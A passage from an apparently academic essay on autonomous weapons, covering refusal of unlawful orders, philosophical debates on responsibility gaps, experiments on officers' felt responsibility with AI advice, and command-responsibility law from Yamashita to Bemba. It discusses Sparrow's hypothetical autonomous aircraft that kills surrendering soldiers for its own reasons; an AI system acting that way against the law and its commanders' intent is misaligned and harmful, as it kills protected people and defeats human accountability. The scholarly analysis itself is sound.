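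The ICRC considers the concern about dignity most acute when an autonomous weapon targets people directly, and suggests that the ethical boundary may lie there. Being most cautious there is sensible, though calling a crewed truck an "object" understates how close a drone that attacks it is to that boundary. The ICRC also asks for a close connection between what the person who activates a weapon intends and the results of each attack. This demand is stronger than the appeal to dignity because it applies to the tea-stall customers as well as the driver, and because a general can fail to meet it even when the drone does everything he told it to.

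### The order that a soldier must refuse

On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, its army brought forward the evening curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border. Many villagers were away at work and had no way of knowing. The commander of a Border Police battalion, Shmuel Malinki, told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after five o'clock. When one of them asked about people coming home from work, Malinki answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". At Kafr Qasim his men killed nearly 50 villagers, including women and children, as they returned. In other villages under the same order, officers let the latecomers go home.

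An Israeli military court convicted Malinki and seven others in 1958 and held that a soldier must disobey an order so plainly criminal that a "black flag" flies above it. The order's unlawfulness must be obvious to anyone with a working conscience, not a fault that only a lawyer would notice. The authorities later reduced the sentences, and all eight were free by 1960, but the principle has remained part of Israeli law.

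Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, limits when orders excuse a crime rather than telling soldiers to refuse them. A person who commits a crime under orders is excused only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse mainly applies to war crimes.

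A drone never refuses an order in this sense, because a rule that makes it abort an attack is itself an order. Arkin's ethical governor blocked the attack at the cemetery only because somebody had given it a rule about such places, and somebody with the right permissions could remove that rule.

When autonomous weapons replace soldiers, armies lose people who might refuse to take part in a massacre, or decline to kill even when killing would be lawful. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot at an enemy who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because the man seemed too much like a fellow creature. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that a targeting system may correctly identify a lawful target and still miss the reasons not to attack it, and that nobody could train it on all of those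 reasons. Leveringhaus bases his own objection to autonomous weapons on the loss of this restraint. He argues that a decent person might rather not kill an enemy soldier even when doing so would not violate the soldier's rights, and that nobody can change their mind once the drone has been launched. He does not think the loss is decisive, and would accept it if the weapons saved enough lives.

Refusal can also restrain governments. McMahan hopes that soldiers who believe it is wrong to fight in an unjust war will refuse to do so, and that leaders who expect refusals will be slower to start one. But a government with enough drones would need far fewer people to agree to fight. Refusals also alert commanders to bad orders. If three platoons report that they will not carry out an order, headquarters learns that something is wrong with it, but if drones carry out the same order, headquarters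 receives only a report of a successful mission.

But soldiers who can hold back from an order can also exceed it. Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant in Afghanistan, left his base without permission in 2012 and went from house to house shooting civilians. A drone with the same orders would have stayed on the base. Paul Fussell, an infantry veteran whom Luban quotes, wrote that men at the front relieve their terror by "crazy brutality and sadism". When an order is lawful and careful, a machine that follows it exactly will spare people whom angry or frightened soldiers would have killed. In some wars, that gain might be large.

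Machines enforcing the 1956 curfew would have treated every village alike. Malinki's order would have made them kill the returning workers everywhere, including in villages where officers held back. If they had instead been ordered to let latecomers through, they would have killed nobody, even at Kafr Qasim. Whether an army is safer with machines that can't refuse orders therefore depends on whether its crimes are more likely to start with its commanders or its soldiers, and an army can't be relied on to judge that about itself.

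The last people who can refuse are the technicians who prepare the drone for flight, but they work far from the road and see settings instead of villagers. A technician who reads "attack anything that moves after five o'clock" can recognise that the order is manifestly unlawful. One who loads a casualty threshold of 20 for supply trucks may be helping to kill just as many people, but could hardly call that order manifestly unlawful, because experts disagree widely about acceptable numbers. If the settings arrive as a file that the technician can't read, even Malinki's order would go through unnoticed.

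## Deciding who is morally responsible for a wrongful killing

Suppose the patrol's drone destroys a civilian bus and kills the eleven people on board. The bus was green with a flat roof rack, and the drone's software mistook it for a military truck. Nobody wanted to kill civilians. The engineer had tested the software and reported its error rates, the ministry had approved it, the technician had loaded the right file, and the commander had chosen a lawful class of target. The passengers' families will want to know whom to blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame, and that this responsibility gap is a reason not to use such weapons.

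### Machines that learn

Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for something only if they have suitable control over it, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. Users of ordinary machines have this control because the operating manual explains what the machine will do. People who burn down their houses with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm.

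Matthias thinks learning machines make such cases common. In one of his examples, a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents could not have expected it. A programmer who writes every line of code can find and correct each error, but one who trains a neural network can only test it from the outside. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

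The full argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can predict or control some of the things a learning machine does well enough.
3. So no person is responsible for those things.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines and must therefore find new ways to assign responsibility rather than ban them.

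The second step applies less strongly to the patrol's drone than to the robot dog. The drone learned from labelled pictures before the flight and does not change during it, so the ministry can measure how often it fails even though nobody can read the rule it learned. Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility. But a surgeon who knows that an operation kills 3% of patients can't guarantee survival either, and still has to justify operating.

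### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war with a harder case than the bus. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for a reason rather than by mistake, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who should face trial for the aircraft's act and rules out each candidate.

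The programmers of an autonomous weapon are responsible for a wrongful killing if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to the people who used it anyway. The more the weapon acts on what it has learned, the less its choices depend on its programmers. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

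Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders the guns to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that this works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

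The machine cannot be morally responsible either. Holding it responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment has to involve suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person whose death mattered as much as a soldier's, so armies would gain nothing by sending it to war in a soldier's place.

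Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He believes a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin". He allows for accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, because using them is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

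Even if Sparrow is right about his aircraft, his argument does not apply to the attack on the bus, because the patrol's drone had no reasons of its own and mistook the bus for a truck. Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray, so by his account the commander would be responsible for the attack. A responsibility gap would require a machine that forms and revises something like beliefs and values without being a moral person. A weapon controlled by a language model might come closer to this, because such models can write out reasons for a strike, though it is debatable whether the model acts on them.

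The comparison with child soldiers also helps Sparrow's opponents. Most people blame commanders more when they send children into battle. Sparrow could reply that people blame commanders for using children, not for each killing the children commit. Much of the later debate is about whether that kind of blame is enough.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have it. By his definition, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would lead to it in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a road, and it hits a bus. The commander controls whether people on the road face any risk from the drone, but not whether it hits that particular bus, because on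 another evening the same order might have led it to hit a truck or nothing.

The earlier figures were 300 civilian vehicles on the road and an error rate of one in a thousand on the strict setting. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the drone attacks at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The chance would be zero if the drone stayed on the ground, so the commander created this risk by launching the drone and has to justify taking it, whether or not the drone hit anything.

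Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer whose machine kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. The commander, unlike the killer, means well, so Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the leader of a mountain rescue service sends rangers on a dangerous rescue and both the injured climber and a ranger die. The leader is answerable for the deaths and so must explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on the evidence available and how carefully the leader weighed the risk.

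According to Himmelreich, three claims about the bus cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control whether the drone hit this bus.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the drone hitting this bus.

Himmelreich rejects the last claim and says that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Other philosophers reject the claim that responsibility requires control. Some believe in moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for results they did not control. Others think it is enough to trace a result back to an earlier decision that somebody did control. Nathan Wood, for example, thinks decisions made before deployment can be enough.

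Himmelreich's view has the odd implication that two commanders who give the same order on equally busy roads bear the same responsibility, even if one drone hits a bus and the other hits nothing. The victims' families may find that cold. But the view has a practical advantage, because an army that accepted it would question commanders about reckless launches even when no one was harmed.

Himmelreich's view is less convincing when nobody knew about the danger. Suppose the software mistakes almost every green bus with a roof rack for a troop carrier, and the tests included no such buses. The commander relied on an error rate of one in a thousand, but for such a bus an attack was nearly certain. Himmelreich argues that mistakes are foreseeable because no human or machine is perfect at telling targets apart, but that general fact gave the commander no useful warning about green buses. He also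 leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk a commander took.

In that case the testers are more to blame than the commander. If such buses were common on the road, leaving them out of the tests was careless. If the testers were as thorough as anyone could reasonably expect, nobody deserves blame, and the deaths are an accident of the kind Robillard describes. But a ministry knows that software of this kind picks up rules nobody intended, so it has a duty to look for them and can't call every learned error an accident.

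### Whether any blame is missing

Oimann and Salatino (2025) distinguish between responsibility for using a machine that might cause harm and responsibility for the harm itself. When a human pilot commits a war crime, the pilot is responsible for the killing, and the commander may also bear some responsibility. If a machine replaces the pilot, the commander is still responsible for sending it, but nobody takes over the pilot's share. They doubt that all of that share can pass to the commander.

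They also report a reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who ask why the blame in the two cases should add up to the same amount. A man who pushes a rock off a cliff onto a hiker deserves a lot of blame, but if frost loosens the same rock, nobody asks what happened to the blame he would have deserved. A park manager who ignored warnings about the cliff may deserve some blame, but only for ignoring them. This is a strong reply to the claim that the commander must bear all the blame the pilot would have borne. It implies that deliberately using human pilots to commit a crime involves more wrongdoing than an accident with a drone, which seems right.

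But the families may want more than someone to blame. The philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps in responsibility, each of which could arise after the attack on the bus.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have found the flaw |
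| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in what happened | The commander can't explain why the drone mistook the bus for a truck |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain it to citizens | The minister says that the manufacturer's software is confidential |
| Active responsibility | People who are able and willing to prevent harm | Nobody checked what the buses on that road look like |

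These gaps can occur separately. For example, a court of inquiry could find that a tester was careless and still get no explanation from the minister. The fourth gap arises before the attack, and only closing that gap could have saved the passengers.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control of a weapon. Its behavior must respond to human reasons (tracking), and it must be traceable to a person who understands it (tracing).

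A weapon meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander uses a drone to attack vehicles because they are military. If the drone would attack any vehicle with a certain green shape, whether it carried soldiers or schoolchildren, its behaviour does not track the commander's reason. Having a person control the drone would not necessarily help, because someone who approved every match would also attack a school bus with that shape.

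The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The patrol fails this condition if, as before, the engineer doesn't know the road and the commander doesn't know the error rates. An army could correct this fairly easily by telling the commander the error rates. Tracking is harder to achieve, because informing the commander does not change what the software responds to.

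Himmelreich notes that tracking demands a lot of the weapon, and his own definition of control of the commander. An army could require both, and forbid commanders to take the risk with any weapon that tracks their reasons poorly. It would still have to decide how good the tracking must be. A drone at the strict setting tracks the commander's reason better than one at the loose setting, but the tracking condition doesn't settle which is good enough.

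### Many people and one bus

The philosopher Seumas Miller understands collective responsibility as something that individuals bear jointly. When several people contribute to a shared end, each is responsible for the result together with the others, and adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. On this view, the designers, officers and operators of an autonomous weapon could be jointly responsible for what it does. The view fits the patrol's engineer and commander, who both want to destroy enemy trucks, better than it fits the labeller, who may not have known that the pictures would train a weapon. Since nobody meant to destroy a bus, the people involved are responsible for that result only if they also foresaw such errors or should have foreseen them.

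Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who study responsibility with game theory, consider people responsible for a result only if their choices helped bring it about and they had an alternative that was less likely to do so. A group decision leaves a void if nobody is responsible for some feature of the result, and it fragments responsibility if different people are responsible for different features. Braham and van Hees showed that a procedure that rules out both voids and fragmentation must in effect let one person decide.

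In a hypothetical example of fragmentation, the commander sends the drone to either a busy road with 300 civilian vehicles or a quiet one with 30. The engineer independently chooses either the loose or the strict setting, with the same error rates as before.

| Average number of civilian vehicles attacked | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Busy road | 3 | 0.3 |
| Quiet road | 0.3 | 0.03 |

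If the commander chooses the busy road and the engineer chooses the loose setting, the drone attacks three civilian vehicles on average. Each can truthfully say that the average would have been a tenth as high if the other had chosen differently. The commander is responsible for the road and the engineer for the setting, but neither chose the combination. A person who had chosen both would not have this excuse.

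The result applies only in part to an army, because an army is not a committee. A commander who sees the engineer's setting, and can change it or cancel the flight, makes the final decision about the setting and the flight together and can be held responsible for both. If the setting is locked and the commander never sees it, responsibility is fragmented even though one person is formally in charge.

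Despite this result, an army might reasonably accept some fragmentation because it adds a second check. If the engineer and the commander must both agree before a flight, either can stop a dangerous one. Someone who shares Miller's view would also hold the two responsible for more than their separate choices, provided that each knew what the other was doing.

### Accepting blame before the launch

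Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would close the responsibility gap by having someone accept responsibility in advance. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) describes and criticises their proposal. People who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may act in ways nobody can predict. In Taddeo and Blanchard's view, if these people go ahead, they make a "moral gambit" and accept moral responsibility for those actions too. Taddeo and Blanchard want institutions to make this fair by ensuring that people understand the weapon, justify each use, audit the process and provide remedies for mistakes. They limit the proposal to non-lethal weapons, so it would not cover the patrol, though an army might be tempted to extend it.

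Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce such promises. His main example is the American strike in Kabul in 2021. A Pentagon investigation found no violation of the law, two senior commanders recommended against punishing anyone, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 report by Amnesty International, which found that American military justice relied largely on soldiers' own accounts. Commanders decided whether to send a case to trial, even when an investigation might cast doubt on their own conduct. Officers who accept responsibility but expect no consequences may use the weapons too freely.

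Chomanski also suggests that if armies did enforce the promises, officers might refuse to use a weapon even when it would save lives, because they would get the blame for a disaster but not for deaths the weapon could have prevented. He compares them to officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. In the early 1980s an FDA team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team's supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

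The Kabul case is good evidence that armies are lenient with their own members, but people controlled that strike. This leniency is a problem with military institutions that would exist without autonomous weapons, and no theory of responsibility can solve it. The danger of too much caution seems smaller for the patrol, because the army can let a truck go and look for it again the next day. The danger would be greater for a weapon that protects a town from incoming rockets.

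Another difficulty is that the proposal is better at ensuring that someone will answer to the victims' families than at finding someone who deserves blame. A man who agrees to take the blame for any theft his neighbour commits may have to pay for what the neighbour steals, but he does not become a thief. Similarly, an officer who signs a form before the flight may owe the families an explanation, an apology and help, but signing does not make the officer guilty of an error that nobody could have foreseen. And a captain whose general orders the flight may not be free to refuse to sign.

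### When a gap might be welcome

The philosopher John Danaher first warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but can find no wrongdoer who deserves it. He later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option fails someone with a serious moral claim. People who have to make such a choice may deceive themselves about how hard it is, leave it to others, or carry the guilt. All of these responses have drawbacks, which letting a machine choose could sometimes spare people.

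If the patrol found the truck loaded with rockets, it could face a tragic choice in which either the people beside the truck or the people in the town might die. An officer who had to decide might suffer for years whatever happened. But the drone would not relieve anyone of the choice, because a senior command had already made it when it set the casualty threshold. The bus involved no such choice, because nobody had to weigh the passengers against anyone else, and a better test might have saved them. Danaher's argument is therefore a poor defence of a responsibility gap in that case. Even for tragic choices, guilt may be useful if it makes officers look harder for an alternative to killing.

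### Whom people blame

Whether someone is responsible for a killing is a different question from whether others blame them or whether they feel responsible. Psychologists have studied the last two questions. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen tested how the public reacts to a case based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

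According to Oimann and Salatino's summary, participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible. The Japanese participants considered the general equally responsible whether he had sent the machine or a human pilot, while the Germans and Americans considered him more responsible when he had sent the machine. Even then, they held him less responsible than participants in the other group held the pilot. Some of the pilot's blame therefore did not pass to the general, which is not a mistake if Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right. Blaming the machine is harder to defend, since nearly all philosophers in the debate deny that present machines can be responsible for anything.

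### How responsible officers feel

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that AI can act as "a kind of moral car wash" by putting calculations and confidence scores between leaders and the violence they order. If so, people who use AI will probably feel less responsible for what they do.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Attacking was clearly right in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. There were also moral dilemmas, in which attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI system.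 After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

Participants attacked in 96% of the clear cases for attack, 2% of the clear cases against and 60% of the dilemmas. Their average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it, a difference of only six points on a 200-point scale. The partial eta squared was 0.25, so the presence of AI accounted for a quarter of the variation in ratings that other measured effects did not explain. Researchers usually call that a large effect. The drop was fairly consistent, but most participants still felt largely responsible. Having 4 seconds instead of 15 lowered the average rating from 73.3 to 70.8, with a partial eta squared of 0.18, most clearly in the moral dilemmas.

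A small fall in felt responsibility matters most if it changes what people do. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar experiment with cadets and officers, included obviously wrong AI recommendations. Participants with AI support were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable advice, and time pressure did not make this worse. They again felt less responsible with AI, but seemed to feel somewhat more responsible when the AI made a mistake. The Australian Army's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports experiments in which AI that analysed images had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. The danger is therefore probably greatest when officers can't easily check the software's output.

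In all these experiments a person made the final decision, so the software was a decision-support system. The commander of an autonomous weapon is more like someone who gives an order and leaves others to carry it out. *Only giving orders?* tested that relationship without AI. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander told the agent whether to give the victim a painful shock. The researchers measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, by asking participants to estimate the time between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter to people who feel they caused the result.

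In one study, people felt less sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The lost agency did not appear to pass to the commanders, who also felt less agency when they gave an order than when they acted themselves. If this holds in war, when one person orders a killing and another carries it out, both may feel less like its author, even if no machine is involved. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that junior cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians even when they chose freely, and attributes this to the military environment rather than to the kind of person who joins.

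Replacing the person who carries out orders with a machine may partly restore the commander's feeling of responsibility. Oimann and Salatino describe a 2021 experiment by Caspar and colleagues in which commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person, perhaps because they thought a robot had less freedom to refuse. But brain scans in the same research showed less activity in areas linked with empathy when people decided which orders to give than when they carried out the act themselves. The patrol's commander might therefore accept responsibility for the bus more readily than for a soldier's crime, but still feel little empathy for the passengers.

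Oimann and Salatino point out that an officer who feels no responsibility may still bear it, and that a strong feeling of responsibility does not prove guilt. But they think feelings should affect how armies assign responsibility, because superiors may give tasks to machines to escape punishment. The public might make that easier, since Kneer and Christen's participants were willing to blame the aircraft. If a ministry attributed the killings on the bus to "an error by the drone", many people might accept the explanation.

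## Holding a commander legally to account

A court cannot try a drone, so a prosecutor investigating the eleven deaths on the bus has to find a person to charge. The patrol's commander is the obvious candidate. Nobody claims that the commander ordered an attack on a bus, but under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

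### From Manila to My Lai

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered enormous numbers of civilians there, especially in Manila. An American military commission tried him late in 1945 without requiring proof that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita argued that the American advance had cut his communications and that he had little practical control over the naval troops who did much of the killing in Manila. The commission convicted him, the US Supreme Court let the verdict stand, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946.

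Legal scholars trace the modern doctrine to this trial. According to Zamani in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, a commander could now be held responsible for what he had failed to prevent as well as for what he had ordered. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in the Supreme Court, complained that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his troops and then condemned him for lacking it. The patrol's commander can't reach the drone either, but that excuse is weaker than Yamashita's because the commander knew before the launch that nobody could recall it.

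An American court later applied a much more lenient rule to an American officer. In March 1968, soldiers of Charlie Company killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam while their commander, Captain Ernest Medina, was close by. At his court-martial in 1971, the judge told the military jury that Medina was responsible for his men's killings only if he actually knew that they were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongly failed to act. The Army's own field manual also held commanders responsible for what they should have known. The jury acquitted Medina after about an hour. Requiring actual knowledge is a flawed rule because it lets an officer avoid guilt by not asking what his soldiers are doing.

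### What a commander had reason to know

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by people under their command, and to suppress and report any that occur. Article 86 makes commanders liable if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to, and they did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it. A prosecutor can therefore rely on the information a commander had, without proving what the commander concluded from it.

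The statute of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made superiors liable if they "had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes, so its judges had to decide how much information was enough. In 2000 the trial judges sentenced Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, to 45 years, after reasoning that a commander who is ignorant through negligence is as liable as one who knows. The appeal judges rejected that reading in 2004, overturned most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the appeal judges required information that was actually available to the superior and put him on notice of offences. In an earlier appeal, about the Čelebići prison camp, the judges had held that the superior need not have read the information, so an unopened report on his desk could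 be enough.

The Rome Statute sets a test that is easier for prosecutors to meet. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for what he or she "should have known" in the circumstances. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. Forces committed a crime that the court has power to try.
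2. The accused had effective command and control, or authority and control, over those forces.
3. The accused knew or should have known that the forces were committing the crime or were about to.
4. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it for investigation.
5. The crime resulted from the accused's failure to control the forces properly.

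The fourth element decided the International Criminal Court's most important case on the subject. Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his Congolese militia into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support that country's president. His men murdered, raped and looted. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but in 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the conviction covered acts outside the charges, and that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country from a distance. They said that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not list missed opportunities with hindsight.

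That reasoning would help the patrol's commander for the period after take-off, when the commander could take no measures, but much less for the hours before, when a single order could have cancelled the flight.

### Three commanders and one bus

Suppose again that the drone's software mistakes almost every green bus with a flat roof rack for a military truck, and consider three versions of the commander. The first read a test report describing this error, then launched the drone over a road that such buses use. The second never asked for the report, which was in a file at the ministry. The third read a report on software without the error, but the manufacturer replaced it with a version that has the error the day before the flight.

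All three prosecutions fail at the first element. Command responsibility makes a superior liable for somebody else's crime, and here nobody else has committed one. The drone cannot form an intention, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. Articles 86 and 87 also concern only human subordinates. Alessandra Spadaro, whom Zamani cites, considers it particularly difficult to establish a superior-subordinate relationship with an autonomous weapon, but under the current treaties it seems impossible.

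The prosecutor could look for a human subordinate instead. But the technician loaded the file as instructed, and the engineer works for a company outside the chain of command. Either may have been careless, but carelessness is not a war crime, so neither committed a crime that the commander should have prevented.

A legislature could fix this by treating a weapon's unlawful attack as if a soldier had committed it. The three commanders would then fare differently.

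| | Read the report | Never asked for it | Software changed after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had reason to know (*Blaškić*) | Yes | No, unless the report had reached headquarters | No |
| Should have known (Article 28) | Yes | Probably | Only if there was reason to expect a change |
| What the commander could have done | Cancel the flight or move the boundary | Ask for the report | Ask whether this was the version tested |

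Even the case against the first commander depends on how the testers worded their report. If they wrote "The software attacks green buses with roof racks", they warned of particular victims, whereas "The software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in a thousand" describes a risk present on every flight. A ministry that prefers the statistical wording would be protecting its commanders from prosecution, whether or not it meant to.

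The second commander would escape liability under *Blaškić* but probably not under Article 28. In an early decision in the Bemba case, the court's judges said that "should have known" obliges commanders to take active steps to find out what their troops are doing. That duty could easily extend to asking how a weapon performed in its tests. Zamani objects that the standard assumes commanders can foresee a weapon's behaviour, when they often cannot. That is a good defence for an officer who read the test report and misunderstood it, but asking for the report takes no technical knowledge. Rigorous technical training would make commanders easier to convict. Jonathan Kwik, another scholar whom Zamani discusses, recommends it so that commanders act on a concrete understanding of a weapon's limits rather than a vague sense that something could go wrong.

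The third commander is probably innocent under any standard. Whoever released the new version without testing it is more to blame, and may be a civilian in another country.

Even if the law were repaired, the drone's speed would make it hard to hold a commander responsible. The doctrine assumes that some time passes between a warning and a crime. At My Lai the killing lasted for hours, so the jury had to consider what Medina knew during the morning. The patrol's drone might match a vehicle and fire within two seconds. Malik and colleagues point out that a system acting at machine speed may produce no information that puts a commander on notice before the harm occurs.

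This difficulty is greatest on the first flight. If the drone burns a bus on Monday and the commander sees the pictures that evening, sending it out unchanged on Tuesday is different, because the commander now has notice of a particular error and has had a night to act on it. Command responsibility therefore suits a fleet that flies for weeks better than a single mission. But this depends on somebody examining each wreck and reporting what it was, because a weapon that destroys itself on impact brings back no pictures.

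### Charging the commander with the attack itself

If no human subordinate committed the crime, a prosecutor could treat the commander as the attacker, like an officer who fires a howitzer. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

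The second of these crimes could apply to a general who set a casualty threshold of 50 for trucks carrying spare tyres. It does not fit the bus strike well, because the passengers did not die as a side effect of a strike on a truck. But the commander did not direct the attack at civilians in the ordinary sense either, because the order was to look for trucks.

The commander's state of mind matters even more. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and a person knows of a consequence only if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Zamani notes that the International Criminal Court applied this standard in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, and declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harm and accept the risk.

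The earlier error rates show how hard this requirement is to meet. On the strict setting, the 26% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is only a risk. On the loose setting, with the same 300 civilian vehicles, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A commander who knows that figure is close to knowing that civilians will be hit, but a court that demands virtual certainty might still acquit. On a road with 30 civilian vehicles, the loose setting gives only a 26% chance, so choosing it could be nearly criminal on one road and clearly not criminal on another.

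The Yugoslav tribunal was less demanding, and convicted people who gave an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. The appeal judges in *Blaškić* added that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Malik and colleagues quote this as part of the rule on command responsibility, but the judges were discussing orders, so the remark applies directly to an officer who launches a drone. The tribunal also held that an attack on civilians can be wilful if the attacker was reckless, meaning aware of a serious risk and willing to take it. Under that standard, the commander who had read about the green buses could well be convicted, but the one who had never asked for the report probably could not.

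Zamani surveys several scholars' proposals to widen individual liability further. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, like an innocent courier who delivers a bomb, so that the person who sends the weapon commits the crime through it. This approach doesn't require a human subordinate, but the prosecutor still has to show that the sender had enough control and foresaw the likely result. Marta Bo would base liability on negligent supervision and on reckless reliance on systems that the user doesn't understand, which would cover the second commander.

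Other proposals concern the people who build the weapon. Luciano Floridi suggests that everyone involved in designing, deploying or supervising a system could share liability if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Alice Giannini would let indifference to civilian harm, when built into a weapon's design or oversight, substitute for intent. Under the current Rome Statute, an engineer who helps with a crime must have acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who cuts corners to win a contract has no such purpose. There is a good case for punishing an engineer who conceals a known fault. Punishing everyone who worked on a weapon that later failed would be much harder to defend, because the labeller who followed instructions would be punished alongside the manager who suppressed the test.

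Gabriel Hallevy goes further and would hold some AI systems themselves criminally liable, much as the law does with corporations. But a corporation has money to lose and directors who care about losing it, while a drone has neither. Convicting the drone would also officially endorse the ministry's excuse that the drone made an error.

### Making the state answer

The victims' families may have a better claim against the state than a prosecutor has against any individual. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army, under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Malik and colleagues argue that the state is therefore responsible for an attack by a weapon its armed force has fielded, regardless of who or what carried it out.

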